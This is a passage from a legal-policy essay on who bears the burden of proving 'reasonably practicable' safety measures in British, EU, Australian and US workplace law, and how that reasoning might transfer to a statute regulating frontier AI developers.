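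Lord Justice Tuckey accepted that section 40 made an "inroad into the presumption of innocence". A jury that was unsure whether Davies could reasonably have done more might still have to convict him. But the European Court of Human Rights had held in 1988 that presumptions against an accused person are lawful within reasonable limits. To find those limits, Tuckey asked what the prosecution had to prove first, whether the accused would have trouble proving his part, and what threat to society the law was meant to combat.

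He concluded that the legal burden was justified, necessary and proportionate, for these reasons:

- The Act regulates people who have chosen to run a business or other work activity, probably for gain. By entering a regulated field, they have accepted its controls.
- The prosecution must first prove the duty and the breach. *R v Davies* came before *Chargot*, but *Davies v Health and Safety Executive*, a case summary, quotes Tuckey's remark that this "is not a formality", for instance when the cause of an accident is unknown.
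- The defendant knows what precautions it took and when, and may prove in any way it likes that they were enough.
- With only an evidential burden on the defendant, the trial would turn on the precautions that the regulator proposed instead of on the defendant's conduct. Enforcement could become very difficult in complicated cases where only the defendant had the expertise.
- The defendant did not face prison.

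### The burden after prison became possible

The last of those reasons soon weakened. The Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008 made these offences punishable by up to two years in prison. A company cannot go to prison, but section 37 also makes a director guilty if the company committed the offence with the director's consent or connivance, or because of the director's neglect. Green and Moody (2021), in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions*, discuss the higher stakes for individuals and report that about 8% of health and safety convictions in 2019/20 led to immediate custody.

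A nursing home company and its director relied on the change when they challenged *Davies* in 2021. A resident had died of burns after two carers put her in a scalding bath. The prosecution said that properly maintained valves to control the water temperature would have prevented her death. Both defendants asked that their burden be evidential only.

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) records the defendants' arguments against the reverse burden. They called the distinction between regulatory and "truly criminal" offences arbitrary, citing a Law Commission paper that called it "familiar but misleading". They said that HSE had ample powers to investigate, and that both sides called expert witnesses in virtually every such trial anyway. They added that since 1994 juries had been able to draw conclusions from a defendant's silence, an advantage the prosecution lacked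 when Parliament wrote section 40.

In 2021 the court refused permission to appeal, mainly because it considered itself bound by Lord Hope's approval of *Davies* in *Chargot*. He gave that approval after Parliament had introduced the prison sentences. He had some difficulty with part of the reasoning in *Davies*, but he thought the purpose of the Act still made the burden proportionate. The 2021 court did not weigh most of the new arguments. Its decision settles the law on section 40 but does not show how a court would judge a similar clause in a new statute.

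### What the conviction figures show

HSE wins most of its prosecutions. It completed 246 in 2024/25, with a conviction rate of 96%. At its annual meeting in July 2026, it reported 250 prosecutions and a conviction rate of 88% for the latest 12 months, according to Gordons' *HSE provides enforcement insight in its Annual General Meeting* (2026), a law firm's summary. Prosecutions used to be more common. British Safety Council's *HSE inspections up, but prosecutions down over past year* (2023) counts 361 in 2018/19 and 216 in 2022/23, when the conviction rate was 94%.

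These rates are weak evidence about section 40, because few defendants contest the charge. *An inspection of legal casework in the Health and Safety Executive* (2025), by the prosecution inspectorate HMCPSI, reports that HSE brings about 300 prosecutions a year and that 95% end in early guilty pleas. That leaves about 15 cases a year, some of which will be about something other than reasonable practicability.

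HSE also chooses which cases to bring. Since 2022 its lawyers, rather than its inspectors, have made that decision, and they must find both a realistic prospect of conviction and a public interest in prosecuting. Screening cases this way should produce a high conviction rate under any burden of proof. The rate's latest fall, to 88%, happened without any change to section 40, so other factors clearly affect it.

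The reverse burden may still have an effect that does not show up in these figures. A company that doubts it can prove its case has a reason to plead guilty, and its plea looks the same in the statistics as one from a company with no defence. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar cases under different burdens of proof.

### Do the court's reasons apply to AI developers?

A new AI statute could copy the wording of section 40, but *Chargot* approved the burden only for the 1974 Act. A court would have to ask Tuckey's questions again and might answer them differently. In 2007, for example, the Court of Appeal read down a reverse burden in the Official Secrets Act 1989 to an evidential one.

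One reason for the reverse burden, that the defendant freely chose to enter a regulated activity, applies well to frontier AI developers. A company that trains a frontier model for profit has chosen its business at least as freely as Davies chose his. But a company can only accept controls that exist, so this reason would be weaker for models released before the law took effect. A court might also hesitate to call an offence "regulatory" if it concerned mass deaths and carried a long prison sentence.

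Requiring the prosecution to prove a breach first would protect AI developers more than it protects most employers. Suppose a chatbot gives a man instructions for making a poison and he kills a neighbour with it. Under a law copied from section 3, the prosecution would have to prove that the developer exposed the neighbour to a material risk. The developer could reply that the man would have found the same instructions in a library, much as the headmaster could say that children meet steps everywhere.

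If no one had yet died, the prosecution would have to identify the risk and prove that it was real. This would apply to many of the harms that worry writers on frontier AI, which are catastrophes that have not happened. Experts may disagree about whether a model poses such a risk, and section 40 does not relieve the prosecution of proving that it does. The reverse burden would matter only once the jury was sure that the risk was more than trivial or fanciful. That threshold is low, but a jury might find it hard to say whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster meets it.

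The defendant's knowledge justifies the reverse burden more strongly for some facts than for others. An AI developer knows which tests it ran, which safeguards it considered and what expense, delay or loss of usefulness they would have caused. Tuckey was talking about complex cases with state-of-the-art technology when he said that the defendant may be the only one who really knows what it did to avoid a risk. But the developer also has to prove how much a missing safeguard would have reduced the risk. Engineers can tell how a valve affects the temperature of bath water, but a developer may have no reliable way to tell how another month of safety training would affect the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

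A developer could argue from this that the burden is unfair because it concerns something "difficult for him to prove", in the words of Tuckey's test. The reply would be that the developer created the uncertainty by building the system, and that the prosecution is even less able to resolve it. That is a reasonable argument for putting the burden on the developer, but it goes further than *Davies*, where the court assumed that the defendant would have the facts.

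The difficulty of enforcement carries over to frontier AI if the expertise is mostly inside the companies, though how far would depend on the regulator's powers. A regulator that could demand internal documents and run its own tests on a model would be in the position that the nursing home attributed to HSE, able to investigate fully and call its own experts. Without those powers, a regulator would need a reverse burden more, but it would also struggle to prove material risk, which it must do before the burden shifts to the developer.

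An AI catastrophe could be far worse than any workplace accident, but that gives a drafter only limited help in justifying a reversed burden. A court would want to know why the reversal was needed to deal with the threat, and a large number of potential victims does not explain that. The nursing home's lawyers pointed out that the Crown still has to prove dangerous driving, even though 160,597 people were injured on British roads in 2018.

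The drafter of an AI law would decide whether offenders could go to prison. If only companies could commit the offence and the only penalty was a fine, the argument that defendants don't face prison would apply in full. If executives could go to prison, the government would need to rely on Lord Hope's view that a safety law's purpose can justify the reverse burden even then. He said that about an Act that had been in force for more than 30 years, and a court might demand more justification for a new one.

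## Why did the European Commission's challenge to the UK duty fail?

The European Commission lost because it did not prove that British law fell short of EU law. The Commission thought the 1974 Act was too lenient because the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" let employers cite the cost of a precaution as a reason for not taking it. On 14 June 2007 the European Court of Justice dismissed the action (Case C-127/05) without deciding whether employers may weigh cost against safety.

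### The duty in the directive

*Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (1989), which lawyers call the Framework Directive, is still the EU's general law on safety at work. Article 5(1) requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Article 5(4) allows member states to limit or exclude an employer's responsibility for "unusual and unforeseeable circumstances" beyond its control, or for exceptional events whose consequences it could not have avoided with all due care. Neither paragraph mentions cost, and the preamble states that safety at work should not be "subordinated to purely economic considerations".

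Earlier directives had been more lenient towards employers. According to ETUI-REHS, a trade union research institute in Brussels, the British government got the "reasonably practicable" clause into the 1980s directives on lead, asbestos and noise, when it could veto them.

Britain and Ireland asked for the clause again while the Council was negotiating the Framework Directive. According to the opinion of the Advocate General, the member of the Court who recommends a decision to the judges, the two governments argued that their judges had to read statutes literally and would apply an absolute duty more rigidly than continental judges (Mengozzi, 2007, *Conclusioni Avvocato generale, 18 gennaio 2007, C-127/05*). The Council added Article 5(4) instead of the clause. The Commission stated in the minutes that the exception for exceptional events did not leave employers free to decide whether to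 take a measure based on the time, trouble and expense involved.

### What the Commission argued

The Commission first complained to the UK in 1997 and went to court in 2005. The European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007) sets out both sides' arguments. The Commission accepted that no employer can make a workplace perfectly safe, but argued that employers should be responsible for any harm to workers, however careful they had been, unless Article 5(4) applied. In its view, Article 5(4) covered only force majeure (overwhelming events outside a party's control), which ruled out the UK's defence of gross disproportion.

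This argument combined two complaints. One was about liability after an accident. Under British law, an employer that fits every guard that exists is not liable if a worker still loses a finger, and the Commission wanted it held responsible. The other was about how much prevention the law requires before anyone is hurt. British law may excuse an employer that leaves off a guard because it costs too much. The Commission concentrated on liability, which weakened its case.

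### How the UK defended the clause

The UK replied that Article 5(1) identifies who must protect workers but leaves each state to choose the form of liability. It said the content of the duty comes from Articles 6 to 12 and from the general principle of proportionality. Article 6, for example, requires employers to evaluate "the risks which cannot be avoided" and to replace dangerous things with less dangerous ones, both of which imply that some risk will remain.

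The UK also stressed that its test was strict, because criminal liability was "automatic" unless the employer proved gross disproportion, and courts ignored the employer's own finances. It thus relied on the reverse burden in section 40 as evidence that its law protected workers well enough.

The government added that prosecution deters employers better than claims for damages, because employers can insure against damages. Injured workers could still obtain social security and sue for negligence. The government also produced statistics showing that the UK had fewer workplace accidents than most of Europe.

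ETUI-REHS disputed these claims in *"Reasonably practicable" clause flouts the framework directive*, a report published three months before the judgment. The statistics covered only fatal accidents and those causing at least three days' absence, and employers under-reported the absence cases. Research published by HSE in 2006 put the rate of such cases at 1,300 per 100,000 workers, about three times the rate employers reported. The institute also doubted that accident rates could show much about one clause in a whole system of prevention, whichever side cited them. This objection is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who cites Britain's safety record in favour of an ALARP duty for AI.

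As a fallback, the UK argued that its clause had the same scope as Article 5(4). This was hard to defend, since British employers can plead gross disproportion even when the danger is ordinary and foreseeable. ETUI-REHS cited *Latimer v AEC* (1953), in which an employer did not have to close a factory whose floor was slippery with oil. It also reported that the courts had acquitted the employer in *R v HTM*, the case of the two men electrocuted while moving equipment, but the 2006 appeal had only settled what evidence the jury could hear.

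### The Advocate General's two answers

Mengozzi recommended that the Court dismiss the action. He conceded that Article 5(4) looked at first sight like a rule of strict (no-fault) liability, because letting states excuse employers in the listed situations seems to imply that states may not excuse them in any others.

He rejected that inference because Article 5(4) begins by preserving an option for member states, which would be an odd way to impose a major new obligation on them. He also thought it implausible that the legislators had introduced no-fault liability by implication, when some states, including the UK, had little experience of it. The drafting history suggested that they had added the paragraph to clarify the employer's duty.

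On his reading, an employer must prevent or limit every foreseeable risk as far as the state of technology allows. It is liable if it fails to do so, but not for risks that nobody could have foreseen or avoided.

He found a further gap in the Commission's case. A state could satisfy the directive through civil liability even if its criminal law was narrower, but the Commission had not examined whether British workers' right to sue for negligence was broad enough to do so. An AI law could similarly combine a criminal duty limited by cost with broader civil liability to victims.

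Mengozzi wrote, however, that the Commission should win if the Court read the action as a challenge to the amount of prevention that British law requires. On that reading, the standard for employers would be whether it was technically possible to remove or reduce the risk. The British test allows an employer to leave a removable risk in place because of the cost, and he thought this incompatible with Article 5(1), even if employers rarely succeeded with that argument.

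His test resembles the stricter British duty to do whatever is "practicable". But he covered the point in nine short paragraphs and described it as entirely subsidiary.

### What the Court held

The Court rejected no-fault liability in terms similar to Mengozzi's. Article 5(1) "simply embodies the general duty of safety" and does not specify any form of liability. Article 5(4) sets out how much room states have in writing their own laws, and does not oblige them to make employers liable without fault. The Council's refusal to include the British clause did not change this. The Commission also had not shown that no-fault liability was the only way to improve safety at work.

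The judges then considered whether the clause reduced the amount of prevention required, a step Mengozzi had thought they were unlikely to take. The Commission called the duty absolute, but it had conceded that employers need not remove all risk, and that an employer might find a risk so small that no precaution was necessary. It mainly argued that the employer would still be responsible if an accident happened.

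That left the Court without a clear account of what employers had to do before an accident. It reasoned that the significance of a limit on a duty depends on what the duty requires, which the Commission had not sufficiently explained. The Commission also had not shown how a clause about criminal liability could affect the general duty in the directive. It lost because in proceedings of this kind the Commission must prove the infringement and "may not rely on any presumption".

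The British clause survived in Luxembourg because the Commission, which wanted more safety, had the burden of proof and left a gap in its argument. The burden of proof had also decided *Edwards*, but there it was on the mine owner, who lost the case.

### What the Court left open

The Court decided that Article 5 does not require no-fault liability. It did not decide that weighing cost against safety is acceptable in principle, or that the gross disproportion test satisfies Article 5(1). It neither adopted nor rejected Mengozzi's test of technical possibility, and it did not rule on the UK's fallback argument that the clause matches Article 5(4). The UK had pointed to the employer's burden of proof, but the Court did not say whether the clause would have been lawful without that burden, and nobody had asked whether the burden was fair to defendants.

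The clause survived because the Commission had failed to show what was wrong with it, but both sides claimed that the judgment had settled more than this. The Health and Safety Executive's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), a press release issued on the day of the judgment, said the Court had "upheld" the British phrase. ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers' health and safety* (2007) told trade unionists that the ruling accepted financial limits on the duty.

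Lawyers were more cautious. In *Being reasonable*, McDonald (2007) advised claimants to cite Mengozzi's opinion and expected the Court to accept his reasoning if the Commission brought a better-argued case. That may have been optimistic, since the Court had already considered the question on which Mengozzi thought the Commission should win, and had still dismissed the action. Britain has since left the EU, so the Commission can no longer bring such a case against it.

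Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, thought the Commission had chosen a poor test case, because it could not effectively contest what the UK told the Court about British law and because employers hardly ever succeed with the "reasonably practicable" argument under section 2. He suggested the Commission might have done better to wait for a real dispute between British parties, with British lawyers on both sides.

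### An absolute duty or a qualified one?

The directive concerns workers, not the wider public harms addressed by the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. But the case raised a choice that anyone drafting a safety duty for frontier AI developers would also face. The law could impose an absolute duty and list the permitted excuses, or limit the duty from the start to what is reasonably practicable.

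Suppose a developer could add a screening system that stops its model from helping users make biological weapons. The system is expected to save five lives a year, worth £10 million at £2 million each. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to pay up to £100 million a year for it. These figures are invented. The table applies three possible duties to the developer and assumes that nobody disputes the risk.

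| What happens | Absolute duty, as the Commission read it | Duty to do what is technically possible, as Mengozzi read it | Duty limited to what is reasonably practicable, as in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system costs £50 million. The developer refuses it, and nobody is hurt | Unclear | Breach | Breach |
| The system costs £500 million. The developer refuses it, and nobody is hurt | Unclear | Breach | No breach, if the developer proves its figures |
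| The system costs £500 million. The developer refuses it, and a user kills people with the model's help | Liable | Liable | No breach, if the developer proves its figures |
| The developer takes every technically possible precaution, and a user still kills people | Liable, unless the event was exceptional | Not liable | Not liable |

The Commission lost its case because of the gap shown by the two "unclear" entries. A law that only holds developers responsible for disasters does not specify which safeguards they must install beforehand. This matters more for AI than for factories, because a regulator would want to act before the first catastrophe. The directive partly fills the gap with the specific duties in Articles 6 to 12, and an AI statute with an absolute duty would need a similar list.

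A developer that had worked out the price of the screening system and decided against it could hardly claim that the attack was unforeseeable. A developer that had never investigated the danger might find that claim easier to make, which would reward ignorance. The directive guards against this by requiring employers to assess risks, and an AI law with the same exception would need the same requirement.

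Mengozzi's test raises a different problem, because a developer can always reduce a model's risk by not releasing it. He accepted that employers need not provide a workplace free of all risk, so he presumably did not expect them to shut down. A drafter would have to say whether delaying a model, or removing most of its knowledge of biology, counts as a technically possible safeguard. If every such step counted, the duty could amount to a ban. The British test can count lost usefulness as part of the sacrifice, though the developer would have to prove how large the loss would be.

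The two forms of duty differ less than they appear to. Before the European Court, the UK described reasonable practicability as a "defence" to automatic liability, although the Court of Appeal had held in *R v HTM* that it was part of the definition of the duty. A statute could impose an absolute duty on developers, list gross disproportion among the exceptions, and require developers to prove it. This would produce the same results as the last column of the table. Listing gross disproportion as an exception might also weaken a human-rights challenge to the burden of proof.

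According to Stewart, Ireland compromised in its 2005 safety law by keeping the phrase "reasonably practicable" but redefining it to fit the exceptions in Article 5(4), apparently with the Commission's approval. A drafter who borrows the British phrase for AI therefore has to define it and say whether cost alone can excuse a developer that refuses a safeguard against a danger it has foreseen.

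## How does Australia keep the duty without reversing the burden?

Australian businesses must make work as safe as is reasonably practicable, much as British ones must, but in Australia the prosecution has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the business left out a reasonably practicable precaution. New South Wales and Queensland used to put part of that burden on the accused, but stopped when they adopted a national model law, which followed a review in 2008 and 2009.

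### The duty in the model Act

Each Australian state and territory has its own workplace safety law. Most have adopted a national model Act, which binds nobody until a parliament adopts it, though Victoria keeps a similar Act of its own. Safe Work Australia maintains the model, and the current text is its *Model WHS Bill* (2025). Section 19 places the main duty on any "person conducting a business or undertaking", who must, so far as is reasonably practicable, ensure the health and safety of workers and ensure that the work does not put other people at risk. Section 17 requires eliminating a risk if that is reasonably practicable, and otherwise minimising it.

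The British Act leaves the meaning of "reasonably practicable" to the courts. Section 18 of the model Act defines it as what could reasonably be done at the time, after weighing all relevant matters, including:

- how likely the hazard or risk is to occur
- how much harm it might do
- what the duty holder knows, or ought reasonably to know, about the risk and the ways of reducing it
- whether those ways are available and suitable
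- what they cost, including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk

The duty holder must assess the risk and the available precautions before considering cost. SafeWork NSW, the New South Wales regulator, describes this as first working out what is possible and then asking whether it is reasonable to do all of it. Under the words "ought reasonably to know", an AI developer could not excuse itself by saying it had never tested for a danger that a competent developer would have looked for.

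Section 18 treats gross disproportion slightly differently from *Edwards*, as one of several matters a court weighs rather than the test itself. Victoria's Act lists cost but does not mention gross disproportion.

Australia's model Act leaves the burden with the prosecution simply by omitting an equivalent of section 40, the British clause that makes the accused prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. In both countries, the definition of the duty itself limits it to what is reasonably practicable, as the Court of Appeal held for Britain in *R v HTM*. A drafter could therefore copy the British duty for AI developers and decide separately whether to add the reverse burden.

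### New South Wales before the change

The Occupational Health and Safety Act 1983 of New South Wales worded the duty more strictly, requiring employers to "ensure" the health, safety and welfare of their employees without limiting the duty to what was reasonably practicable. An accused employer could defend itself by proving, on the balance of probabilities, either that compliance was not reasonably practicable or that the offence had causes beyond its control that it could not practicably have guarded against. An Act of 2000 kept this arrangement.

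New South Wales's Industrial Court read the duty as absolute. The High Court of Australia's *Kirk v Industrial Relations Commission of New South Wales* (2010) shows the result. Graeme Kirk was a director of a company that owned a farm, but he had no farming experience and left the work to an experienced manager, Graham Palmer. In March 2001 Palmer was taking steel to fencing contractors on an all-terrain vehicle when, for reasons nobody knew, he left the road and drove down a steep slope with no track. The vehicle overturned and killed him.

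The charges mostly repeated the words of the Act. They alleged, for example, that the company had failed to maintain safe systems of work for the vehicle, without describing what was wrong with the system or how to fix it. The Industrial Court convicted both Kirk and the company. In its view, the prosecutor did not have to show that the employer should have taken any particular measure. To defend itself, the employer had to prove that no reasonably practicable measure could have dealt with the risk.

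The High Court quashed the convictions. It held that the offence consists of failing to take a particular measure against an identifiable risk, so the charge must identify that measure. Otherwise the accused could not know "what measures they were required to prove were not reasonably practicable". The defence also applied only to the measures named in the charge. The prosecution had also called Kirk as its own witness, which the rules of evidence forbade.

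*Kirk* required prosecutors to name the measure the accused had failed to take. *Chargot*, decided 14 months earlier, did not require this of British prosecutors when someone had been hurt. Under both laws, the accused had to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. A reverse burden can therefore require the accused either to answer a specific proposal or to justify everything it did not do.

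| Law | Must the prosecution name the missing measure? | Who must prove whether it was reasonably practicable? |
|---|---|---|
| UK general duties, after *Chargot* | Not usually, if someone has been hurt | The defendant, on the balance of probabilities |
| New South Wales Act of 1983, after *Kirk* | Yes | The defendant, on the balance of probabilities |
| Model Act | Yes | The prosecution, beyond reasonable doubt |

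An AI law could follow the middle row. The regulator would name a safeguard, and the developer would have to prove that the safeguard was not worth its cost.

### Why the national review left the burden on the prosecution

Before the High Court decided *Kirk*, a three-member panel had recommended dropping the reverse burden. *National Review into Model Occupational Health and Safety Laws* (Stewart-Crompton, Mayman and Sherriff, 2008) reported that only two of the nine main safety Acts, those of New South Wales and Queensland, had one. Unions strongly wanted to keep it, and nearly all the employers who commented opposed it. South Australia, Victoria and Western Australia wanted the prosecution to bear the burden, Queensland defended its own law, and the other five governments took no position.

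The Industry Commission, a federal advisory body, had defended the reverse burden in 1995 by arguing that the duty holder knows most about its own options. The panel saw some merit in this argument but thought the Commission had given too little weight to the regulator's powers of investigation. It suggested that if the accused had to prove its case, fairness might require reducing those powers.

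The panel also quoted *Chugg v Pacific Dunlop*, a 1990 High Court decision on Victorian law. The court said an employer probably knows more about its own workplace, including what a given precaution would cost there, but an inspector may know more about how severe a hazard is across an industry and what other employers do about it. The usual argument for reversing the burden is based only on what the employer knows.

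The panel also considered punishment. It was recommending heavier penalties, including prison, and observed that reverse burdens do not usually accompany such penalties. Britain, however, kept its reverse burden, section 40, when it introduced prison sentences the same year.

Stewart-Crompton and colleagues did not expect the choice of who bears the burden of proof to change most trials. If the prosecution shows an obvious way to remove an obvious risk, a court may infer that the employer should have used it, and the inference is stronger if the employer offers no evidence about cost. The burden then shifts in practice, though not in law. Stewart-Crompton and colleagues still considered the difference "not insubstantial", and recommended that the prosecution prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt.

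### What a prosecutor has to establish

The difference decided *Baiada Poultry Pty Ltd v The Queen* (2012), an appeal to the High Court of Australia in a case under Victoria's Act. Baiada, a chicken processor, hired one contractor to catch and crate chickens at a farm and another to drive them to its plant. In December 2005 one of the catchers, who had no forklift licence, was moving crates onto the truck when a stack fell and killed the driver, Mario Azzopardi.

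A jury convicted Baiada, which had argued that it could rely on experienced contractors to do the work safely. The trial judge had not told the jury that the prosecution had to prove this reliance was not enough. Victoria's Court of Appeal accepted that this was a mistake but upheld the conviction. It reasoned that the danger was obvious, safety instructions would have cost very little, and Baiada could easily have issued them and checked from time to time that the contractors followed them.

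The High Court ordered a new trial because the evidence allowed a jury to convict Baiada but did not compel it to. Baiada's legal right to instruct its contractors showed only that instructing them was possible. The prosecution also had to prove that the duty required Baiada to give instructions, check that they were followed, enforce them, or do some combination of these. The Court of Appeal had not considered how the checking would work, what it would cost or how likely the accident was.

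Baiada had called no witnesses but, unlike the National Coal Board in *Edwards*, it could still insist that the prosecution prove what was reasonably practicable. An AI developer that relied on an outside firm to test its model, or on its business customers to supervise users, could make the same argument. The prosecution would have to prove both that the contract permitted closer supervision and that such supervision was reasonably practicable.

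A designer had won an earlier case in the High Court of Australia, *Slivak v Lurgi (Australia) Pty Ltd* (2001), which was a claim for damages under the ordinary civil standard of proof. Zdenko Slivak was helping to build an industrial filter tower when a steel plate weighing about a tonne slipped off its supports and he fell with it. His employer had built the supports out of square. South Australian law prevented him from suing his employer, so he sued Lurgi, which had designed the tower. An engineer testified that extra supports costing about $2,000 would have prevented the fall, and Lurgi called no expert to contradict him.

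Slivak lost. The majority held that a designer had to make the structure safe to build according to the design, but did not have to guard against builders who departed from it. All five judges agreed that Slivak had the burden of proof, because a law would need clear words to move it to the defendant. Justice Gaudron, who dissented on the result, added that a claimant who shows a simple, cheap and effective precaution may have done enough to require an answer from the defendant, which is only an evidential burden.

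The majority's reading could help AI developers as well. A developer might argue that its model was safe when used as instructed, and that the harm came from a customer who switched off a filter. Section 22 of the model Act places a duty on designers of equipment for use at work, which may not include AI models. Designers must do any necessary testing and pass on the results. But the duty protects people affected by use of the equipment "for a purpose for which it was designed" and by foreseeable activities connected with that use, which would hardly include planning an attack. An AI law would need wording like that of the South Australian Act in *Slivak*, which had a separate rule that machinery must be safe even under "reasonably foreseeable forms of misuse".

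### Whether the change affected safety or convictions

Stewart-Crompton and colleagues compared the two states that had a reverse burden with the rest of the country. They could not establish objectively that the reverse burden had produced a different culture of compliance or a different safety record. Because the evidence was poor, this does not show that the reverse burden had no effect.

National figures from after the change do not show what effect it had. The Department of Jobs and Small Business reported 182 deaths from injuries at work in 2016, or 1.5 per 100,000 workers, about half the rate at the 2007 peak. But most of the jurisdictions in that total had never reversed the burden, and many other things changed over those years. The figure also does not measure convictions in New South Wales. A useful test would compare New South Wales and Queensland with states such as Victoria,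 before and after the change, and count the cases that regulators decided not to bring.

### The duty applied to AI at work

New South Wales has since extended its version of the model Act to AI. Parliament passed the amendments on 12 February 2026, according to a law firm's note, *New South Wales government passes nation-first work health and safety obligations* (Rose, 2026). The amendments concern "digital work systems", defined as an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform.

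A business in New South Wales will have to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that its use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. A new section 21A applies the same duty to systems that allocate work. LSJ's *New WHS duties for digital work systems in NSW*, an article for the state's solicitors, lists excessive workloads, intrusive surveillance and discriminatory decisions among the risks. The amendments use the existing duty, so the prosecution will have to prove that the business failed to do something reasonably practicable.

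Most of this was not yet in force when SafeWork NSW, the regulator, described it in *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*. Only provisions about preparing guidelines took effect on assent, on 18 February 2026, and the main duties were to start on a date set by proclamation. The amendments will also let union officials with entry permits require a business to help them inspect a system when they suspect a breach. The officials must give at least 48 hours' notice, and the power cannot start until a month after the regulator publishes its first guidelines.

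The duty falls on the business that uses the system. Holding Redlich, another law firm, advises that the business remains responsible even if an "upstream" algorithm allocates the work. An employer can reduce a quota or let a human supervisor override the software without knowing much about the underlying model. The amendments are therefore a poor guide to how a prosecutor would prove a case against the company that trained the model.

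### Naming the missing safeguard

Suppose a law like the model Act covered frontier AI developers, and a developer released a model without a filter to block requests for help in making pathogens. After *Kirk*, a charge that the developer "failed to ensure that the model was safe" would be too vague. The regulator would have to name the filter. It would then need evidence on each matter in section 18:

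| What the prosecution would have to show | What the regulator would need |
|---|---|
| The unfiltered model posed a real risk | Test results from the model without its safeguards, and the means to repeat the tests |
| The developer knew of the danger, or should have | Internal test reports and messages, and research published before the release |
| The filter was available and suitable | Proof that it worked on models of this kind at the time, and details of how the developer ran its model |
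| The filter would have reduced the risk | Trials with and without it, including trials against users trying to evade it |
| The cost did not excuse the developer | Figures for computing, delay and the number of harmless requests the filter would have blocked |

A regulator that can inspect several developers might have an advantage over any one of them, as *Chugg* suggests. If two rivals already ran such a filter, their experience would show that it was available and roughly what it cost. The accused developer would then have trouble staying silent, whoever bore the formal burden of proof.

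The prosecution's task is much harder if no company has tried the safeguard. If the regulator believed that a different training method would have made the model less likely to deceive its users, it might have to train a comparable model to prove it, and the result would still have to convince the jury beyond reasonable doubt. If the experiment was inconclusive, the developer would be acquitted under the model Act. Under the old New South Wales law, once the regulator had proved the risk and named the training method, the developer would have had to prove that the method was not reasonably practicable.

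## Why must US safety agencies usually prove the risk themselves?

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US federal agencies act, whoever proposes a rule or order has the burden of proof unless Congress provides otherwise. An agency must therefore make the case for limiting an industry's use of a chemical, but a company must make the case for being allowed to sell a drug or run a reactor. A safety law for frontier AI developers would probably leave the burden on the government if it neither assigned the burden nor required developers to apply for a licence.

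### The benzene limit

The leading case concerned benzene, a solvent and petrol ingredient that causes leukaemia at high exposures. In 1978 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1.

OSHA had little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million. A Dow Chemical study had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 were expected, and the three had apparently never been exposed to more than 9 parts per million. But the researchers thought that other chemicals might have caused the deaths. OSHA relied instead on its general policy for substances that cause cancer. Under that policy, it presumed that no level was safe unless industry proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as the industry could reach without ruin. Industry could not have met that burden, because even its own witnesses agreed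 that only zero exposure would guarantee every worker's safety.

In July 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit by five votes to four, without a majority opinion. Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, wrote for a plurality that a "safe" workplace is not a risk-free one. Before tightening the standard, OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit "more likely than not" presented a significant risk to health. In his view, OSHA had in effect shifted the burden of proof to industry, which the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave it no power to do. Stevens noted that Congress had explicitly required pesticide makers to prove their products safe. He inferred from its silence in the 1970 Act that the ordinary rule applied, under which the agency proposing a regulation must justify it.

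Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples. If the odds were one in a billion that a drink of chlorinated water would cause a fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour would be fatal, a reasonable person might well act. He left the agency to judge the cases in between, a millionfold range. *Affirmative safety* suggests a figure within that range, 1 in 100,000, for AI catastrophes, though Stevens was discussing one person's chance of death rather than the chance of a disaster that kills many.

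OSHA did not need scientific certainty. It could make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and it did not have to wait for deaths. An AI agency under a similar law could therefore act before the first catastrophe, but it could not act merely because nobody had proved the models safe. Justice Marshall, who dissented with three others, objected that an agency without good data would have to wait for deaths or pretend to know how large the risk was.

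Only three Justices joined the passage on the burden of proof. Justice Powell agreed that OSHA had to find a significant risk, but thought it had at least tried to prove one. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the choice between lives and costs to the Secretary of Labor. A year later, a majority confirmed that every OSHA standard for toxic substances must address a significant risk, so this requirement no longer depends on the plurality opinion.

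The requirement can block a rule even when experts are worried. According to a Justice Department brief, all the medical experts consulted about cottonseed oil mills agreed that the dust there was more than a nuisance and recommended medical checks for the workers. But in 1985 the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence of significant risk to justify lower exposure limits.

A British court might also have excused an employer that refused to meet the tighter benzene limit. An industry witness estimated that the new limit would prevent at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is a yearly risk of 1 in 90,000 for each worker, well inside the band that HSE calls tolerable if ALARP. The new standard's recurring costs were about $34 million a year, or more than $100 million for each death prevented, which is far more than any disproportion factor that HSE uses would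 justify. But the British employer would have had to prove that the witness was right, whereas the US limit fell because OSHA had not proved its case.

### Why "feasible" does not mean "reasonably practicable"

The 1970 Act requires standards for toxic substances to protect workers "to the extent feasible". The benzene decision left open whether OSHA also had to weigh costs against benefits. The Supreme Court answered that question in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), known as the Cotton Dust case.

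Cotton dust causes byssinosis, or "brown lung", which had severely disabled an estimated 35,000 current and former mill workers. OSHA had solid evidence of a significant risk. One study found that a quarter of workers had at least a mild form of the disease at 500 micrograms of dust per cubic metre, and OSHA expected 12.7% to have it at its new limit of 200. OSHA estimated that compliance would cost the industry $656.5 million. The manufacturers argued that OSHA had to show a reasonable relationship between this cost and the benefits.

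Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, relied on dictionaries that defined "feasible" as "capable of being done". He reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it put workers' health above every consideration except whether the protection was achievable. If OSHA could set a looser limit because a cost-benefit analysis favoured it, the word "feasible" would have no effect.

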